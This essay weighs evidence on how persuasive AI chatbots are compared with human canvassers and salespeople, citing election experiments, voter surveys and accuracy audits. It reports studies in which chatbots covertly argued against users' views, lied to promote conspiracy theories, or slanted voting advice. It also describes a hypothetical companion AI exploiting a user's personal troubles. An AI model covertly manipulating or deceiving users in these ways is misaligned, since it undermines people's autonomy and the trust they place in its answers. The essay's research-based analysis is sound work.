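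Chen and colleagues used the low figure because field experiments often find that campaigns have minimal effects, and because experts tend to overestimate persuasion. A chatbot's effect should shrink less outside experiments than an advertisement's, since someone who types replies is at least paying attention. But 100% is surely too high. The researchers noticed from the transcripts that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people from Meta.

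The estimate also uses older models, which were only about as persuasive as advertisements. In a later experiment, from August 2025, Chen and colleagues found that newer models had an effect about 50% larger than that of a campaign video on immigration. If the lasting effect of a conversation has also grown by 50%, AI's cost falls to between $32 and $49. That saving is useful, but it matters much less than whether advertisements keep 1% or 14% of their effect.

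### People who go to a chatbot themselves

All these costs arise because a campaign has to find its audience. The best reply to Simon and Tadepalli is that the companies that run popular chatbots already have one. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily.

Some of these people spend hours on political questions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who already used ChatGPT for meal planning and job hunting, and who discussed his midterm ballot with it for hours. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose. Nobody had to get Johnson's attention, and he trusted the chatbot enough to use its answers, although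 he called it a people pleaser.

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for election information vary with the question pollsters ask. The largest of the surveys, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), questioned 5,273 adults in mid-October. Only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, with a rate of 11% among those under 50 and 4% among older people. Two fifths of these users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions for how to vote.

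Other surveys give higher figures, but they measure different things. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of registered voters said in May that they were likely to look for political information from chatbots. They were predicting their own behaviour six months before the vote. In Verasight's survey, 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. The other 44% could include anyone who has ever asked one about a law or a senator.

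Erikson (2026) reports in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* that nearly 5% of British voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the local elections in May. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their parliamentary election in October 2025.

Even Pew Research Center's low figure of 3% is about 8 million of the roughly 260 million adults in the US, more than 200 times the number of conversations Vector counted. If a chatbot changed the intended vote of one in 25 of them, as in the *Nature* study, that would be about 330,000 people. This is a thought experiment, because the chatbots in that study were instructed to support one candidate, while companies say they want their ordinary products to be neutral. But a slight, consistent slant in a popular chatbot could matter much more than an excellent texting agent. Wilkins quotes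 Rand warning that AI companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they set up their models to favour one side.

### Does ordinary use change political views?

There is little direct evidence. The closest experiments tested chatbots that researchers had built to inform voters. In a study of 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign, a Stanford team tested a chatbot that based its answers on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election website. *A nonpartisan source grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that participants who used the chatbot rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. They also said they were more likely to vote and felt more positive about the other party's supporters.

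Macdonald (2026) describes three experiments in which Semra Sevi and colleagues invited nearly 2,900 young voters with no party affiliation to use a similar chatbot. The chatbot had large effects on what they knew. So a chatbot can change what people know, and how likely they say they are to vote, without arguing for a side. But carefully designed tools based on selected sources may affect people differently from a general chatbot, and neither team measured the effect of ordinary, repeated use.

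Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to NPR that chatbots may reinforce whatever views their users already lean towards. People would then become more confident without learning much. He gave no measurements of this effect. If he is right, surveys of average opinion could miss it entirely, because people on the left and right would move in opposite directions.

The consultancy Dewey Square tested how seven chatbots and AI search tools answered real questions from voters, in work for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports the results from October. About 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. For questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or wrong, and 5.9% had errors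 that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic responded that the researchers had done part of their testing through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had compared the interface with the ordinary website and found similar results.

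A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their mind. Linch's definition of persuasion excludes such an error but includes a systematic slant, even an unintended one. Before the Dutch election, the country's data protection authority found that popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often, according to Erikson. Before the municipal elections in March, it found that chatbots recommended local parties less often than national ones, probably because they had less information about the local parties. The authority's tests don't show how many voters followed the skewed advice.

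Campaigns are also trying to influence these answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes CampSight, which the liberal group Run for Something built to show candidates what chatbots write about them. One candidate for a transit board near Denver found that chatbots didn't recognise the race, so he got Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents. Tim Chambers of Dewey Square, which ran the accuracy tests, says candidates increasingly ask for help with how AI describes them.

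In the Denver case, the candidate's effort made the answers more accurate. A campaign could use the same methods to spread a flattering and incomplete account, which the chatbot would repeat to people who think they are getting neutral information. The campaign would be intentionally persuading people, and the chatbot would only pass on its message. Such a case would show that chatbots are a useful channel for campaigns, but much less about how well AI persuades.

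### Shopping and companionship

Advertising gives companies a direct reason to steer their users. Erikson writes that OpenAI is testing ads in ChatGPT and warns that sponsored political content could follow. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* traces the commercial race to ChatGPT's search feature in late 2024 and OpenAI's web browser in October 2025, which can both help collect advertising data. It also notes that many users already suspect that companies are paying to appear in ChatGPT's answers.

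An incentive and a large audience make commercial persuasion likely, but they aren't evidence of how well it works. It is also sometimes hard to separate from help. A chatbot that recommends a good pair of shoes influences a purchase in the way its user wanted, but if it recommends a worse pair because the manufacturer paid, it is serving the manufacturer. To measure the effect of sponsorship, researchers would need to randomly assign shoppers to neutral or sponsored answers and compare what they buy.

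Companion chatbots raise a similar problem, because they may have much more information about their users. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her employer's AI about her divorce, debts and exhaustion, and then asks it whether she should accept extra shifts at reduced pay. The AI would have the information to choose the argument most likely to work on her, and nobody else would see the conversation.

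To support this fear, the article reports that personalised content is 65% more persuasive than messages from humans or from AI without personal information, and four times as effective as advertising at changing political opinions. These figures don't establish how persuasive a companion would be. In the Levers study, personal details added very little to AI's effect. The fourfold figure resembles the American result in the *Nature* study, which came from a single conversation between each participant and an AI they had no long history with.

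The best measurement of a longer relationship is still the small week-long WhatsApp experiment, in which more participants did what the AI asked than what the human asked. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached to them. But people in the quiz experiment became less willing to follow an AI that had misled them. An AI companion that gives mostly good advice might keep its user's trust for years, and nobody has measured how far it could then use that trust to sell or campaign.

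These everyday uses weaken the argument that AI will have little influence because it can't get attention. They are less useful as evidence of how skilled AI is at persuasion, because Linch doesn't count an AI's audience, or the trust it has earned by being useful, as part of that skill.

### Professionals face the same obstacles

Human persuaders also have to find listeners, earn trust, compete with rivals and accept that people forget. Hackenburg and colleagues arranged the conversations for both AI and professional canvassers, so neither had to find listeners. Having to find them makes both effects smaller but doesn't by itself change which is larger.

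In the policy experiment, canvassers were a little over half as persuasive as AI. If the same were true of votes, canvassers who held Vector's 35,000 conversations in the worked example would change about 750 intended votes, while AI would change 1,400. AI would still be almost twice as effective, but the difference would be about 650 people after 3 million texts, which is too small to detect in an election result.

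The ranking could change if professionals are better than AI at overcoming these obstacles. Tadepalli observes that a canvasser has to engage people before they close the door, and some canvassers are presumably very good at this. AI's effect in the policy contest was about 12.8 percentage points and the canvassers' was 6.9, so a canvasser who persuaded about 1.9 times as many people to stop and talk would have the same effect as AI per person approached. A friendly person at the door could plausibly do that much better than an unexpected text. But canvassing would be far slower. At 14 minutes each, 35,000 conversations would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

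## Does the lack of visible effects show that AI persuades less well than professionals?

Linch and Tadepalli both observe that AI persuasion has had few visible effects outside experiments. Tadepalli accepts that AI beats skilled people in studies but argues that this success doesn't carry over outside them. Linch instead treats the lack of visible effects as evidence about AI's ability, and ranks it below the median professional. To rank it there, Linch also has to assume that a persuader as good as a professional would have had clearer effects by now.

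### Ability, use and effect

Ability is how well a persuader does at a given task when it gets the chance. Use is how often it gets that chance, and effect is how much the world changes as a result. Effect depends on use as well as ability, so a gifted salesperson with no customers sells nothing, and a mediocre advertisement can win thousands of votes if 40 million people see it.

Linch's four tiers are all meant to describe levels of ability, not how widely AI is used or what effects it has, yet the evidence that Linch trusts most is an impression of AI's "real-world impacts, reach, and apparent prevalence". Researchers can test directly whether an AI has reached either of the two lower tiers by giving it and a person the same task, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The "peak human" tier is harder to test because its examples are people known for their results, which reflect their positions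 as well as their skill. Kissinger negotiated on behalf of the United States, and Trump had a television audience of millions. The superhuman tier has the same problem, since Linch defines it by comparison with these people.

An experiment from late November, after both articles, shows how much less effective persuasion can be when the persuader doesn't have someone's full attention. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

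Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If attitudes on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the hidden persuasion moved them by less than 1 point and the open conversation by about 9, which is similar to the effect of the conversations in the Levers study.

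The hidden effect may even have been zero. If the three groups were equal in size, the standard error of the difference between two of them would be about 0.04 standard deviations, although adjusting for people's earlier views would reduce it. But if a chatbot with tens of millions of users had the same slant, even a real effect of 1 point could sway a lot of people.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. The experiment is better evidence about AI's effect than about its ability, because the tenfold gap has two possible explanations. People may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, or the AI may be bad at working an argument into a conversation about something else. Linch would count the second as a lack of persuasive skill. The experiment also had no human persuaders,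 and a person who tried to change a friend's view of tax policy without raising the subject might do no better.

### How much should weak effects change the estimate?

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI does and doesn't match professionals, and then notices that AI persuasion has had little visible effect. How far they should change their mind depends on how likely weak effects were in each case. If the probability is 0.6 when AI matches professionals and 0.9 when it doesn't, Bayes' rule gives:

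chance that AI matches professionals = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%

Someone who starts with even odds that AI persuades as well as professionals would move to 60 to 40 against after seeing no visible effects. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The change is modest because weak effects were fairly likely whether or not AI matches professionals. The table shows how the answer changes with the circumstances.

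| Illustrative situation | Chance of weak effects if AI matches professionals | Chance of weak effects if it doesn't | Chance of parity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some use of AI persuaders | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Heavy use for several years | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |
| A field where professionals' own effects are hard to see | 0.88 | 0.9 | 49% |

While AI persuaders are only lightly used, the lack of visible effects could have many explanations other than low ability. Low ability would be the obvious explanation if most campaigns and sales teams had relied on them for years without visible effects.

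The conclusion also depends on how strongly someone already believed that AI matches professionals. If the experiments had led them to put the odds at 3 to 1 in favor, weak effects in the first situation would lower those odds only to 2 to 1. The odds would fall below even only if weak effects were less than a third as likely when AI matches professionals as when it doesn't.

Linch could reply that the missing effects count as several pieces of evidence, since striking cases are absent from marketing, sales and diplomacy. If the absence of such cases in each of four industries were independent evidence as strong as that in the first row, even odds of parity would fall to about 16%, and odds of 3 to 1 in favour would fall to about 37%. But this calculation holds only if the industries lack striking cases for separate reasons. If slow adoption explains all four, the other three add very little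 to the first, and an estimate that started at even odds stays near 40%.

### Professionals rarely move general elections either

In elections, we can check how much effect professionals have. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines a meta-analysis of 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. The experiments covered letters, phone calls, canvassing and advertising by American campaigns.

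When campaigns contacted people within two months of a general election, the average effect in the earlier experiments was 0.13 percentage points (−0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence. For personal contact alone, including their own studies, the average was 0.58 points (−0.50 to 1.66).

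Failure to get people's attention can't explain the new results. Canvassers from Working America knocked on doors and, once they had identified the voter, gave either a persuasive message or an unrelated one. Kalla and Broockman compared only people the canvassers had reached, using surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit. In the experiments that measured support close to the 2016 election, the average effect was almost exactly zero.

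The canvassers were able to persuade voters. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. In Ohio in August 2016, its canvassing increased support for the Democratic Senate candidate, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Kalla and Broockman think that party labels and months of news coverage leave a campaign with little to add by the autumn. Candidates in a primary all belong to the same party, so voters can't use the label to choose between them. Ballot measures also lack party labels, and contact had an average effect of 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0) on them.

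Human persuaders also have larger effects in experiments than in elections. The professional canvassers in the 2026 contest moved people by 6.9 percentage points on policy questions, but canvassers in the field barely change votes for president or senator. Part of this gap exists because choices between candidates are harder to shift than opinions on a policy. The same difference complicates any comparison between AI's experimental results and the midterms.

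If human canvassers had held the 35,000 conversations that Vector counted, they would have gained about 200 votes at 0.58 points per conversation, or about 580 at the top of the interval. AI would have gained roughly 500 to 700 based on the American results in the *Nature* study, though those participants were paid and answered immediately. These numbers are far too small to see in an election result. We should therefore expect no visible swing in the midterms whether AI is better than professionals, equal to them or somewhat worse.

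This is a bigger problem for using Tadepalli's polling argument to judge AI's ability than for Linch's argument, which relies mainly on other industries. A company can count what each salesperson sells, and often pays them accordingly. If an AI sold as well as the median salesperson, the company would probably notice and buy more of it.

### The case for ranking AI lower

Tadepalli points out that persuasive AI is available to every political campaign and intelligence agency in the world. It is also available to sales teams and fundraisers, and all of these groups have a reason to use it if it works. A company doesn't have to trust the published experiments, because it can assign half of its potential customers to an AI and compare the results. Use should grow quickly wherever such trials succeed, so low use is some evidence that AI doesn't persuade well.

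Cases where AI was used for persuasion and did worse than humans, or people expected it to, support Linch's ranking more directly than a general absence of striking cases. AI-written cold emails did worse than human-written ones, and the scam organisations that Gressel and colleagues studied used ChatGPT but left the most valuable stage to people. However, the scam interviews began in late 2024, and forced labour was cheap, which gave the organisations less reason to replace people with AI.

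The experiments also leave out much of what professionals do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave both the AI and the human persuaders a listener and a topic, but professionals often have to find the right person, choose the moment and maintain a relationship. The Philadelphia and Ohio results show that timing and the type of election can matter a lot, even for the same canvassers.

Choosing the right voters may matter as much. In a short summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that Working America ran early experiments to find persuadable groups and then concentrated on them. In one state's presidential race, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. But the evidence that the targeted canvassing worked doesn't come from random assignment. It compares how opinion changed among voters whom the organisation did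 and didn't contact in Ohio and North Carolina, and only one of the four estimates for president and senator differed reliably from zero. The targeting also relied on the organisation's statistical analysis rather than the canvassers' charm, and there is no obvious reason why AI should be bad at such analysis.

The way AI is trained is another reason to expect it to be weaker at the rest of the job. Language models learn mainly from text and from ratings of their answers by people or other models. Text can teach a model what people believe without teaching it what would change their minds. Models get little practice at trying to persuade a particular person and seeing whether it worked, whereas a canvasser finds out within minutes whether someone will donate. In programming, a computer can check millions of attempts automatically. Practising persuasion on real people is slow and expensive,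 and practising on other AIs is cheaper but may teach tricks that work only on AIs.

The experiments suggest that lack of practice matters less for short conversations. Canvassers with years of practice still lost to AI. AI can also learn from feedback, since the Levers researchers used earlier conversations to make open models more persuasive. Companies that run chatbots have far more conversations to learn from, including some in which users write that they have changed their minds. Lack of practice is a more convincing explanation for weakness in sales or diplomacy, where a persuader may wait months to learn whether an approach worked and can't easily repeat it.

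### How AI could be skilled and still leave few traces

Organisations may not yet be making full use of AI's ability to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues published their contest less than five months before the midterms, and few campaigns used texting agents. Republican strategists told NPR after the election that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements and had not yet experimented with much of it. Linch replies that AI has spread faster than almost any earlier technology. That is true of chatbots in general, but a campaign can use ChatGPT every day to draft press releases without setting up an AI to argue with voters. The texting agents that campaigns did set up mostly avoided the long, factual replies that won the contest.

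AI companies also restrict what their models will do. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory and permitted it to lie. Several leading models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote the theories. Instructing a model to give only accurate information also made it much less effective at promoting them. Both restrictions limit what people can do with a model, even if it could persuade well without them.

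ChatGPT's behaviour around the midterms also suggests a restriction. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes how people in five states with close Senate races put the same questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The questions included whom to vote for, given a priority such as the cost of childcare. Before the election, ChatGPT named a better match in 2 of 576 answers. When the Princeton researchers repeated the exercise about a week after the election, asking whom people should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, OpenAI's official source of voting information, and afterwards none did. These preliminary results suggest that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more cautious for the election.

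ChatGPT's answers also tended to lean slightly towards each user's own side, though this was no longer statistically clear after the election. If this lean changes minds at all, it would push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so national averages would barely move.

Restrictions better explain the lack of persuasion by ordinary chatbots, and by businesses that want to follow their supplier's rules, than by people determined to get around the restrictions. Instead of using GPT-5.2, a propagandist or scammer can train an open model to persuade, as the Levers researchers did.

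Some uses of AI for persuasion may be secret. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says that some attempts to influence the midterms may not have come to light, and that people who have been targeted have a reason to keep quiet. The operations that investigators found seem to have achieved little. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew attention mostly from within their own circles. Secrecy also can't fully explain the lack of visible effects, because a large change in votes or sales would be visible even if no one knew who had caused it. Many small successes could still go unnoticed, because they would look like people changing their minds in the usual way.

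People persuaded by an AI may also not pass the message on. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, participants wrote mock social media posts after talking with an AI. The AI's arguments against a conspiracy theory had a large effect on these posts, but its arguments for one had little effect, even though both changed participants' beliefs. If that holds outside experiments, false ideas from chatbots will spread less than the change in private belief suggests.

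Much of the field evidence also concerns models older than most of those in the contest with professionals. If models have become more persuasive since then, the weak effects seen earlier are consistent with the strong results of the later experiments. Linch accepts that this may be true of the newest models but sees no sign of a recent leap. But people have had two years to exploit the models of 2024 and only months to exploit those of 2026, so the lack of visible effects is much weaker evidence that the newer models persuade poorly.
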